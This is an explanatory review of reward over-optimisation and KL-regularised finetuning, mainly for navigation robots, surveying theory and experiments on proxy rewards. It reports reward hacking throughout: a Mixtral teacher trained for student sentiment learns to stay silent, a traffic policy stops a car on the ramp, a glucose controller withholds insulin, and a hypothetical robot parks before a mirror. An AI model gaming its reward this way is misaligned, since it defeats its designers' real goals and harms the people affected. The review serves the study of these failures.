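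The change can also be concentrated at one step. For example, the imitation policy might enter a mirrored dressing room at the first junction in one run out of 148. A finetuned robot that always enters it, and otherwise behaves as before, uses all 5 nats of KL divergence at that step and none at the other 499. For this reason, *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) recommends thinking in terms of the total KL divergence. No KL budget lets the robot choose an event outside its control, such as a wheel slipping.

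For any objective between 0 and 1, such as success, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its average to $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence between the finetuned and imitation policies' distributions over whole runs. At 0.02 nats, success can't fall by more than 10 percentage points, however bad the reward is. At 5 nats, the limit is above 1 and rules nothing out. Even a divergence of 0.02 nats leaves some room for improvement in principle, because raising success from 64.1% to 70.4%, as *PIRLNav* did with finetuning, requires only about 0.009 nats. Actual training probably drifts much further, since it also changes behaviour that has no effect on success.

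### What an imitator cannot rule out

All these distances are measured from the imitation policy, but designers usually trust the demonstrators more, and a policy can be close to one without being close to the other. Suppose people never drive a robot off a landing, but the policy cloned from them does so once in a thousand opportunities. The KL divergence from the demonstrators to the clone, which cloning minimises, is only 0.001 nats. If a finetuned policy is identical to the clone, the divergence from that policy to the clone is zero, but the divergence from it to the demonstrators is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do.

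Cohen and colleagues argue that careful imitation makes this gap unavoidable. They study a Bayesian imitator, which keeps many hypotheses about the demonstrator, weights each by how well it has predicted the data, and averages their predictions. The heavily weighted hypotheses mostly agree in familiar situations but may disagree in new ones, where the data cannot show which is right. The imitator therefore has to assign some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take, and reward training can make those actions more likely.

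Their theorem makes this precise for an imitator $\xi$ that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. Let $K(\cdot)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes something. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before and happens now, after a history $x$. Then for any value $v$ below the best achievable, there is a policy $\pi$ that scores more than $v$ on the utility function $U$ (the flawed objective being maximised) and satisfies

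$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\ <\ \frac{d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(x))}{\log 2},$$

where $d$ is a constant, roughly the length of the code for a planning algorithm. Here KL covers the rest of the agent's lifetime, taking the worst case over what it may observe.

The proof pairs each hypothesis with a variant that makes the same predictions until $E$ occurs and then predicts near-optimal pursuit of the reward. The variant's program needs only a few extra instructions, say $\Delta$ bits, so it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. The two hypotheses agree on everything before $E$, so no demonstrations from that period can change the ratio. When $E$ occurs, the imitator gives at least this much probability to reward-seeking behaviour, and a finetuned policy can switch to it with a one-off increase in divergence from the imitator. If $\Delta$ were 100 bits, the increase would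 be about 69 nats, or 0.007 nats per step over 10,000 steps.

The number of demonstrations does not appear in the bound. More data help only because they leave fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect is very slow, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

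This result does not transfer directly to a household robot. No computer can run the imitator in the theorem, and the theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, not that PPO would find it. A high-scoring policy is dangerous only if near-maximal reward is itself undesirable, an assumption Cohen and colleagues take from earlier work. They don't conclude that KL is the wrong distance. If designers limited total variation distance instead, only reward-maximising actions could become more likely, even if the imitator copied the demonstrator perfectly.

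#### The experiment with a silent teacher

In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the language model Mixtral plays both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher with PPO and rewarded it for the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by another model. They built the policy so that its KL divergence from the original model could not exceed a fixed budget for the whole 256-token episode.

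At 20 nats of divergence from the original model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained a few empty turns, the original model also predicted more of them, so continued silence added almost no divergence. At 10 nats, the teacher moved partly in the same direction. Ten nats corresponds to a probability ratio of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat one in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat one in 84.7%.

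These results come from three runs at 20 nats and three at 10, after the team discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had gained little reward. They support the claim that an imitator readily continues simple behaviour that no demonstrator would show. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't test whether reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple.

A navigation policy that conditions on its recent actions could have the same weakness. After ten turns on the spot, it may assign a high probability to an eleventh. But a cloned network is not a careful Bayesian, and in an unfamiliar room it may be confidently wrong rather than undecided. Its probabilities would then match neither the demonstrators' behaviour nor the uncertainty that its training data warrants. The theory does not estimate how far a policy would have to diverge from such a network to behave differently.

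### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average over hypotheses with a minimum. Their pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability.

Suppose three plausible models of the demonstrator disagree about a robot facing a curtain:

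| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn back | 60% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Wait | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Push through | 0% | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 20% |

If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. So any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. If model A is correct, a robot finetuned under a finite KL limit can't push through the curtain at all.

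The guarantee is hard to use in practice. Neither the exact imitator nor the Bayesian one can be computed, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with the exact imitator. An ensemble of networks might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is good reason to think the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses. Someone also has to answer the imitator's requests for help. The sum of the cubed help probabilities over all time is known to be finite, but this still permits a probability that falls as slowly as $t^{-0.4}$, which would mean roughly 400 requests in the first 10,000 steps. Where the plausible models share no action, every policy is infinitely far from the imitator, so the robot can only stop and ask for help.

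### Correlated proxies and the places a robot visits

Another approach is to make assumptions about the reward instead of the imitator. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that designers choose a reward because it tracks their goal in the behaviour they have in mind. They call a proxy reward $r$-correlated if it has a correlation $r>0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. For a finetuned robot, the base policy would be the imitation policy. By their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

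Hacking, by this definition, requires a larger fall in success than over-optimisation does. In the invented example of the robot that confuses beds with sofas, success rose from 50% to 74% and then, under stronger optimisation, fell to 40%. Over-optimisation begins just after the peak, but hacking begins only when success drops below the initial 50%. A fall from 74% to 60% would be over-optimisation but not hacking.

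Their main theorem bounds the true improvement from below. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy, with standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ over the base policy's visits. Let $J$ be the average discounted reward per step and $\mu$ the occupancy measure, rescaled to sum to one. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})}\right).$$

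The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}-1$ over the finetuned policy's visits. It is large when the robot spends much of its time where the imitation policy rarely went.

The bound comes from rescaling both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 over the base policy's state visits, then writing the proxy as $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder with mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing which states the policy visits can raise the remainder's average by at most the square-root term, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

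In the bed and sofa example, the correlation between proxy and success is 0.77. Treating the three outcomes as actions in a single decision gives:

| KL weight $\beta$ | Actual change in success | Change guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +19 points | at least +13 |
| 0.24 | +24 points | at least +17 |
| 0.05 | −10 points | no worse than −10 |

A designer could calculate the last column without measuring success after finetuning, because the correlation and standard deviations come from imitation runs, where the true reward is easier to check.

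The bound guarantees nothing if the finetuned robot visits even one state that the imitation policy never reaches, because $\chi^2$ is then infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where some policy improves both rewards but the bound can't rise above zero for any policy. In those cases, maximising the bound will prevent hacking but may not improve on the imitation policy.

#### Why a low error in the learned reward is not enough

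Teams that learn a reward from data usually check its error on held-out examples. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error over the base policy's visits is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, the correlation between the learned and true rewards is at least $1-\varepsilon$. This result bounds only the correlation, so the $\chi^2$ term can still be huge.

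Suppose the true reward is 1 in half of the imitation policy's visits and 0 in the others, and the learned reward is correct except at reflections of beds in mirrors. These make up 0.1% of visits, and the learned reward there is 1 instead of 0. Over the policy's visits, the mean squared error is 0.001 and the correlation is at least 0.996. A finetuned robot that parks in front of a mirror reflecting a bed gets the highest possible proxy reward and no true reward. More data from the imitation policy would help only if it included enough of these reflections to correct the mistake.

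In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy a language reward model loses outside its training data. The reward model preferred the answer that a stronger model judged better in 75.91% of pairs when the answers used only word choices supported by its training data, and in 58.10% when they did not. Guessing would give 50%. The share of unsupported answers rose as reinforcement learning continued. Camera images can depart from training data in more ways than text can, so there is no reason to expect learned visual rewards to be safer, though these percentages don't transfer to them.

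#### Why action-level penalties can miss a change of place

The usual KL penalty compares the finetuned policy's actions with the imitation policy's in the states the finetuned robot reaches, but it doesn't penalise the robot for reaching unusual states. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty of this kind, there is an environment and an $r$-correlated proxy for which some policy improves the penalised objective while lowering the true reward.

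Their construction resembles a robot on a platform that it can't climb back onto. The true reward is higher on the platform, but the proxy reward is higher on the floor. At each step on the platform, the robot rolls off with probability 1% under the imitation policy and 2% under the finetuned policy. The KL divergence between the policies is about 0.004 nats per step on the platform and zero on the floor, where they act alike. With a discount factor of 0.99, finetuning still reduces the share of discounted time on the platform from about a half to a third. The robot incurs the KL penalty only until it falls but collects the extra proxy reward from then on, so longer horizons increase the proxy reward gained relative to the penalty.

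The problem mostly disappears in text generation. A language model's state is the text so far, and only one sequence of words leads to it, so Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between actions equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures. A robot can reach the same state by many routes, so this equality may not hold. Evidence that KL penalties work for chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they work for robots.

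### Experiments with occupancy penalties

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested their penalty in a traffic simulator where a trained policy controls some of the cars merging from an on-ramp onto a motorway. The true reward is short commuting times and the proxy is average speed. When the policy was trained on the proxy alone, a controlled car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed by keeping motorway traffic moving quickly, but the cars behind the stopped car waited indefinitely.

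The figures here are median true rewards over five training runs, and higher is better. In the traffic simulator, the base policy, cloned from a standard model of human driving, scored −2.28 thousand, and training on the proxy alone lowered this to −57.38 thousand. Training with an action-level KL penalty gave −1.33 thousand, training with a $\chi^2$ penalty on states and actions visited gave −1.15 thousand, and training directly on the true reward gave −0.93 thousand. The conventional KL penalty was therefore enough to prevent most of the loss in traffic. The two penalties differed more in simulators of blood-glucose control and pandemic policy, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes.

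| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Action-level KL | Occupancy $\chi^2$ | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the glucose simulator, the proxy reward included saving money on insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the action probabilities but took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The action-level penalty prevented this but didn't improve on the base policy, while the occupancy penalty performed nearly as well as training on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, all the penalties fell well short of training on the true reward.

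These figures are optimistic for every method, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty weight by looking at the true reward. In traffic, an action-level KL weight of 0.00025 gave −1.33 thousand, but 0.0001 gave −45.72 thousand. The occupancy penalty was also sensitive to its weight. At half its best weight, the median was still −1.35 thousand, but the standard deviation between runs was about 30 thousand.

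The policies were small networks that took numerical measurements as input rather than camera images. Occupancy measures can't be computed directly in such simulators, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the finetuned policy's visits from the base policy's. Its output estimates the logarithm of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0}$. They had to clip this output to keep training stable.

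This estimate would be harder to trust with camera images. The discriminator could tell the two policies apart by something irrelevant, such as lighting. It could also miss a real difference if two places look alike, because the theorem concerns states and the discriminator would have only images. And the discriminator has to extrapolate where the imitation policy has never been, just as the reward does. A robotics team might still be able to use the theorem to diagnose what a KL penalty leaves out, even if they can't evaluate the bound.

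### Rewards with heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards that can have extremely large errors. It models the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the imitation policy's proxy returns are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the imitation policy.

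With a heavy-tailed proxy, a policy can raise its average reward while staying close to the imitation policy by making very large errors slightly less rare. Suppose the proxy exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the imitation policy, and a new policy raises this probability to $1/t$. The average reward increases by about 1.5 whatever the value of $t$, but the KL divergence from the imitation policy falls from about 0.013 nats at $t=1{,}000$ to about 0.00003 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. With an exponential tail, where the proxy exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, raising the probability to $1/t$ requires close to 1 nat however large $t$ is. So with a heavy tail, a policy can behave normally in all but one run in a million and still have a high average proxy reward. If the true utility has a light tail, its average stays near the imitation policy's. Kwa and colleagues point out that replacing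 action-level KL with KL on occupancy measures doesn't remove this weakness.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true utility without limit if the error and the utility are independent and light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption. If only mediocre outcomes have noisy scores, for example, selecting ever higher scores will mostly pick mediocre outcomes with large errors, even though the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence between error and utility explains the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured in language models, because the reward models they examined themselves appeared light-tailed. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 generated by a chat model, and also searched for sequences with extreme scores. However, one of the tests on random text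 was ambiguous, and no search could cover all possible sequences.

The extension from distributions to policies assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the return depends only on the final state. Text generation fits these assumptions well, but slipping wheels on a robot break the first, and a reward for progress along the way breaks the second. Navigation can easily avoid the heavy-tail problem by using a sparse reward of 1 or 0, since a bounded reward has no heavy tail. The problem is more likely with manipulation rewards that include speed or contact force, because an error in simulated physics can produce enormous values unless designers cap them.

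## Navigation experiments that vary the demonstrations

Human demonstrations are expensive. Ramrakhya and colleagues mention an earlier set of about 80,000 searches that took nearly 2,900 hours of steering and cost $50,000. A program can produce demonstrations almost for free, so they tested whether a robot that copies a program does as well as one that copies people, after cloning and after finetuning. Their 2023 comparison used a small network by today's standards, but it varied the demonstrations while keeping the reward and the finetuning method fixed, so it can show what coverage contributes.

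### Three kinds of demonstration

Shortest-path demonstrations come from a program that has a complete map of the house and takes the shortest path to the nearest bed. Frontier-exploration demonstrations come from a program that builds its own map. The program covers as much of the house as possible, whatever the target, and takes the shortest path to the bed once an object detector finds it. Human demonstrations come from crowd workers who saw only the view from the robot's camera.

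Direct routes are short, so the team matched the three sets by total experience, about 12 million steps each, and not by the number of searches. Cloning gave these results in validation houses:

| Demonstrations | Number | Average length | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 240,000 | about 50 steps | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Frontier exploration | 70,000 | about 170 steps | 44.9% | 21.5% |
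| Human | 77,000 | about 160 steps | 64.1% | 27.1% |

Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average directness of the successful runs, which is 78% for the clone of shortest paths, 48% for the clone of frontier exploration and 42% for the clone of human demonstrations. The shortest-path clone rarely found the bed, but it took a fairly direct route when it did. It probably succeeded mainly when the bed was easy to see from near the start.

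### The imitation gap

The shortest-path program uses information that the robot doesn't have. Ramrakhya and colleagues blame this "imitation gap", a term they take from Weihs and colleagues (2021), for the 6.4%. With enough data, cloning leads the policy towards the teacher's average behaviour across all the situations that look the same to the robot:

$$\pi(a\mid o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\pi^*(a\mid s)\mid o\right].$$

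Here $\pi^*$ is the teacher, $s$ is the full situation, including the map, and $o$ is what the robot has observed so far.

Suppose a corridor ends in two doors, and the bed is behind the left one in 60% of houses. The teacher has a map and always picks the correct door. The clone can't tell the houses apart, so it goes left 60% of the time and picks correctly in 52% of runs ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). After a wrong choice, it is in a room without a bed. The teacher never entered such a room, so no demonstration shows how to leave it and try the other door. A person without a map would sometimes open the wrong door first and then try the other, so a good clone of that person could find the bed in every house, though it would sometimes walk farther.

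In the training houses, however, the shortest-path clone can succeed without searching, because it passes the same corridors many times and can learn, for example, that the one with green wallpaper has a bed on the right. It succeeded in about 48% of a sample of training episodes, compared with 6.4% in validation houses. Most of the gap between training and validation success therefore existed before the robot had received any reward.

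### Finetuning from equal starting points

After finetuning, the human-trained policy was still the best and the shortest-path policy the worst. To check whether this was only because better clones make better finetuned robots, Ramrakhya and colleagues chose three starting policies with the same success on training episodes. The shortest-path clone peaked at about 48%, so they used earlier versions of the other two, from when those clones had reached the same level. After finetuning, success in validation houses was 66.1% for the policy trained on human demonstrations, 51.3% for the one trained on frontier exploration and 43.6% for the one trained on shortest paths.

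The frontier clone started slightly ahead of the human clone in validation houses but finished 15 points behind after finetuning. So success before finetuning, whether in training or validation houses, did not predict success afterwards. Ramrakhya and colleagues conclude that human demonstrations teach navigation strategies that finetuning can build on. Frontier exploration searches the same way whether the target is a bed or a toilet, whereas people look in likely rooms first.

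One weakness of this test is that the human and frontier clones were taken from earlier in training. Early versions of a clone tend to spread probability across more actions, which gives reinforcement learning more variety to choose from. This could explain part of the shortest-path policy's disadvantage, but it is less likely to explain the difference between human and frontier demonstrations, because both of those clones were early versions.

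The shortest-path policy didn't learn from the reward to search as well as the others because, in a house the robot remembers, going straight to the bed already works. Checking another room first only delays success. Delay lowers the return even with a sparse reward, because the discount factor was 0.99. A success worth 1 counts for 0.61 after 50 steps, the average length of the direct routes, and for 0.21 after 156 steps, the average length of a human search. Training therefore favoured remembered routes, and in familiar houses nothing penalised the robot for relying on them.

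Finetuning still helped the shortest-path policy more than it helped the others. Its success rate in validation houses rose from about 6% to 43.6%, so it must have learned something useful for new houses, probably including how to continue after a wrong turn. But it remained 20 percentage points behind the fully trained policy cloned from human demonstrations, which had used no rewards.

#### Episodes that the human clone failed

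Ramrakhya and colleagues also built two subsets of the validation episodes to put the human demonstrations at a disadvantage. For the "shortest-path-favouring" subset, they kept the episodes where the shortest-path clone succeeded and the human clone failed, plus those where both failed. They built a "frontier-favouring" subset in the same way. The human clone scored 0% on both by construction, but after finetuning it scored 57.2%. The finetuned shortest-path policy scored 34.8% on its own subset, up from 5.2%, and the frontier policy scored 43.0%, up from 26.3%.

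By these definitions, the two subsets are the same, since each consists of every episode the human clone failed. This would explain why the human-trained policy scored exactly 57.2% on both, and it means the two comparisons are not independent. The 0% also understates the human clone's ability, which is another case of regressional Goodhart. A long search can depend on one early turn, so some of the clone's failures were bad luck, and it might have succeeded on a second attempt. Still, the result shows that finetuned policies can solve episodes that the human clone failed.

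Finetuning also seems to have made the policy fail some episodes it had previously solved. If the team started from the fully trained human clone, that clone had failed 35.9% of validation episodes, and solving 57.2% of those would add 20.5 percentage points to its success rate. But total success rose by only 6.3 points. In that case, the finetuned policy must have lost about 14 points on episodes the clone had solved, which is more than a fifth of the clone's successes. Some of these losses will also be due to chance. Still, a modest net gain can hide large changes in which episodes a robot solves.

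### How many demonstrations finetuning needs

Ramrakhya and colleagues repeated the two-stage training with between 2,000 and 77,000 human demonstrations. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning with the sparse reward made no progress. More demonstrations improved both the cloned and finetuned policies, but the gain from finetuning shrank from about 10 points at 20,000 demonstrations to 6.3 at 77,000.

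Much of this decline occurs because the better clone has fewer failures left to fix. Finetuning removed about 21% of the clone's failures at 20,000 demonstrations and about 18% at 77,000, a much smaller drop. Some of the remaining failures were also impossible to fix, such as when the robot reached an unlabelled bed. The results therefore don't show that good imitation makes a policy hard to improve with a reward.

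With 35,000 demonstrations, the finetuned policy reached 66.4%, only 4 points below the result with all 77,000. The other 42,000 took people about 1,300 hours, estimated from the average time per demonstration.

Frontier-exploration demonstrations are cheaper, so a team could try to make up for their lower quality by using more of them. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained policies by cloning 10,000 to 150,000 of these demonstrations and found no consistent gain beyond 70,000. They suspect the gains stop because the demonstrations lack target-specific search. They tested only cloning, so more frontier data might still help after finetuning.

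### Overfitting rather than a wrong reward

The finetuned shortest-path policy did well in training houses and badly in validation houses. Ramrakhya and colleagues call this overfitting, which seems right. It can look like reward exploitation, but the sparse reward uses the same criterion as the success rate, so the proxy reward and the true objective were the same in the training houses, apart from the discount factor and labelling errors. The frontier policy had a smaller train-validation gap but did worse than the human-trained policy in both sets of houses, which Ramrakhya and colleagues call underfitting.

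Demonstrations of searching helped, and more training houses might too, but the experiment didn't vary the number of houses. Calling the result a case of Goodhart's law would not suggest a different remedy.

Validation success almost certainly rose during finetuning for all three policies, so this was probably not a validation collapse either, though a gap remained. The shortest-path policy rose from about 6% to 43.6% in validation houses. The frontier policy ended at 51.3%, above the 44.9% of a fully trained frontier clone, and the human-trained policy ended at 66.1%, above its fully trained clone's 64.1%. Finetuning for these two had started from less trained clones, which were presumably worse. These end points can't show whether a policy had been even better partway through finetuning.

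### A case in which success fell

A second round of reward training can also reduce success in unseen houses. Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, trained a search agent by reinforcement learning from the start, without demonstrations. At step $t$ of an episode, it received

$$r_t=2.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{success}]-0.0001+0.25\,\frac{0.995^{\,t}}{v}.$$

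The last term rewards exploration. The team divided each house into 2.5-metre cubes, and $v$ is the number of steps the agent has spent in its current cube. The agent therefore earns the most in new cubes, especially early in the episode.

This exploration reward encourages the agent to search but makes stopping less attractive. Early in an episode, ten steps in a new cube earn about 0.7. If the agent is already beside the target, leaving for ten steps and taking ten more to return delays the success reward by 20 steps, which reduces its discounted value by about 0.45 at a discount factor of 0.99. The agent therefore earns more by exploring first. Ye and colleagues saw agents walk past the target or wander round it before stopping, and suspected that the exploration reward was the cause. This is closer to over-optimisation in the strict sense than anything in the comparison of demonstrations,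 because the wrong behaviour earned more reward.

To fix this, Ye and colleagues tried two ways of finishing training on success alone. Direct tuning continues training the same policy with only the sparse reward for success. Tethering uses a network with two output layers, each with its own policy and critic. For most of training, the first policy controls the agent and learns from the full reward. The second learns from the same runs but is rewarded only for success, with a correction because the first policy chose the actions. The second policy takes control for the last 25 million of roughly 125 million frames.

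| Training | Success in validation houses | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward only | 30.8% ± 1.9 | 7.60% ± 0.64 |
| Direct tuning on success | 23.1% ± 1.8 | 8.43% ± 0.76 |
| Tethered policy | 26.6% ± 1.9 | 9.79% ± 0.82 |

Both methods lowered success and raised SPL, although the 95% confidence intervals for SPL overlap for direct tuning. SPL divided by success rose from 25% to about 37% with either method, so the two tuned agents were equally direct when they succeeded, and tethering had a higher SPL only because it preserved more successes. A similar trade-off appeared on separate test houses after further training with a more realistic vision input. Success was 24.5% and SPL was 6.4% without tethering, compared with 21.1% and 8.1% with it.

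#### Why training on success reduced success

Ye and colleagues found that the tethered agent explored less and often quit early with no target in sight. They link the quitting to errors in the critic. An agent that stops in the wrong place receives 0. If the only reward is for success, continuing can't be worth less than 0, so a correct value estimate is never negative. But if the critic predicts −0.05, a return of 0 is better than expected, and training makes stopping more likely. Long searches are the most vulnerable because, at this discount factor, the reward of 2.5 for a certain success 300 steps away is worth only 0.12, so a small error can push the estimate below zero. The tethered agent did do relatively worse when the target was far away, and Ye and colleagues suggest that a higher discount factor might help.

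The discount factor also makes the training objective differ from the success rate. Suppose one policy succeeds in 30% of episodes after 150 steps and another in 25% after 100 steps. With a reward of 1, their average discounted returns are 0.066 and 0.092, so the training objective ranks the second policy higher, although it succeeds less often. Even a reward for true success can therefore favour speed over reliability. Ye and colleagues didn't measure how much of the fall came from discounting and how much from the critic's errors.

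Their choice of checkpoints may also have exaggerated it. They evaluated each agent about every 4 million frames and reported the checkpoint with the highest validation SPL, so they could have left out a checkpoint that succeeded more often but took longer paths.

It is unclear whether this counts as a validation collapse. The agent was trained with perfect labels for the objects in view. In samples of 300 episodes with such labels, its success rate in training houses was 56.0% before tethering and 54.0% after, well within the margin of error. In validation houses it fell from 58.0% to either 52.2% or 48.7%, as two of the paper's tables disagree. A manual review found 151 failures in 300 episodes, which supports the lower figure. Success therefore roughly held in training houses and fell in validation houses, as the definition requires, but the samples are small.

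Performance dropped more in the same validation houses when only the vision input changed. In normal evaluation, a separate network predicts the object labels from the camera image. One version of the agent, trained on the full reward, could tilt its camera and learned to face the floor most of the time. With perfect labels, it succeeded in 58.0% of episodes, compared with 43.3% for an agent that couldn't tilt. With predicted labels, the figures were 30.8% and 34.4%. The label predictor had trained on forward-facing views and was especially poor at floors. Ye and colleagues think the agent looked down because floors give simpler images that are easier for its memory to handle. Faulty perception can therefore cause a poor validation score even without a faulty reward.

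The experiment shows that a later reward can weaken a skill learned in an earlier stage, even when that reward is closer to the designers' purpose. It can't show what happens when a reward overrides demonstrations, because this agent never imitated anyone. Ramrakhya and colleagues also used a sparse reward and the same discount factor, yet both success and SPL rose. Their agent may have learned to search more robustly from human demonstrations. But they also used different houses and fewer target categories, trained the critic before changing the policy, and finetuned for 300 million steps, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of imitation.

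### Gains in unseen buildings

Recent work on route instructions reports that finetuning improves results in unseen buildings. Hong and colleagues finetuned three other models after imitation, besides the four-billion-parameter model described earlier. Success rose for every model on two standard sets of instructions, R2R-CE and RxR-CE, by between 7.5 and 16.1 percentage points. Their largest model went from 69.2% to 76.7% on R2R-CE and from 64.0% to 80.1% on RxR-CE. Evaluation success fluctuated during training but trended upwards, with no sign of a late collapse in their 40-step runs.

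The reward stage used new episodes instead of the demonstrated ones, with new start and goal positions in the training buildings and instructions written by a language model. In smaller runs with one model, tasks from a single collection of buildings raised R2R-CE success from 65.4% to between 66.6% and 68.5%, while tasks from all three collections raised it to 70.1%. This fits the idea that varied training tasks reduce overfitting.

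In these smaller runs, much of the improvement came from better stopping. Before finetuning, the robot came close enough to the goal in 74.3% of R2R-CE episodes but succeeded in only 65.4%. After training on all three collections, it came close enough in 73.1% and succeeded in 70.1%. A success reward can provide the practice in stopping that demonstrations lack. In the full-scale run with the same model, the robot also came close more often, in 79.4% of episodes.

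Hong and colleagues also varied the demonstrations. Cloning from R2R alone gave 53.6% on R2R-CE. Adding RxR demonstrations raised this to 56.7%, and adding a third collection, ScaleVLN, raised it to 57.9%. The largest gain, to 65.4%, came from adding DAgger data, which covers states the robot reached in the policy's own runs. But each step added data to the previous set, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of demonstration from that of the amount. The earlier comparison did so by matching total steps.

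Comparisons between separate systems are even weaker evidence of a reward's effect. In the results that Hong and colleagues collected, ActiveVLN, a three-billion-parameter model that uses reinforcement learning, scored 50.1% on R2R-CE, while their own model of that size scored 51.6% with imitation alone.

#### Recovery after forced mistakes

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a robot leaves the demonstrated route in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*. Their agent moves between fixed viewpoints in a building. It makes eight attempts at each instruction, and the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. This method, group relative policy optimisation, needs no critic, which avoids having to train a new one after cloning. They also used a small KL penalty. In unseen buildings, the agent's success rate was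 81.88%, compared with 79.40% for an imitation-trained baseline, and its SPL was 72.65%, compared with 69.97%.

They then forced each agent to take its least likely action at each of the first three steps:

| Agent | Success, normal | Success, forced mistakes | SPL, normal | SPL, forced mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation baseline | 79.40% | 74.16% | 69.97% | 47.77% |
| With reward training | 81.88% | 75.35% | 72.65% | 62.66% |

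Reward training made the finetuned agent's recovery from forced mistakes more efficient but not more reliable. Its 14.89-point advantage in SPL, which Li and colleagues present as evidence of robustness, shows that it took much shorter routes than the baseline after its mistakes. But the mistakes lowered its success rate by 6.5 points, slightly more than the baseline's 5.2-point drop.

The reward helps explain this result. It is a score for stopping near the goal minus a quarter of the excess path length relative to the shortest path, so shorter recoveries earn more. However, when all eight attempts fail, those with the least excess walking score above average, and training encourages the robot to fail quickly. Li and colleagues partly counteract this by storing instructions on which every attempt failed and periodically training on expert routes for them. Success rose overall, so this side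 effect did not dominate, but the same reward would be riskier in a search for a bed, where long walks are often necessary.

Hong and colleagues compared a reward that gave successful runs their SPL score, which favours short paths, with one that gave every successful run a 1. On R2R-CE, the second reward produced higher success (70.1% compared with 68.9%) and also higher SPL (65.6% compared with 63.1%), even though the first was based on SPL. On RxR-CE, the second reward was ahead by 3.3 points in success and 3.8 in SPL. These differences are modest and come from a single model.

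These gains are consistent with the poor result for shortest-path demonstrations. A step-by-step instruction gives the robot much of the information that the program gets from the map, such as which door to take, so the robot has what it needs to copy a direct route. When the instruction names only an object, the robot still lacks that information.

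## Audits of navigation agents that score well

A high success rate in unseen buildings shows that an agent usually stops near its goal in the simulator, but not that a real robot could take the same path or that the agent followed its instructions on the way. Several teams have audited high-scoring agents by measuring behaviour that the scores don't cover.

### Sliding along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether results in the Habitat simulator predict results on a physical robot. They trained nine point-goal agents with different sensors and simulator settings. They placed cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room of 6.5 by 10 metres, scanned it in 3D and loaded the scan into the simulator. Each agent attempted the same five routes in the real room and in its simulated copy, three times in each of three obstacle layouts. This made 405 runs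 in each setting, and the robot runs took about 40 hours.

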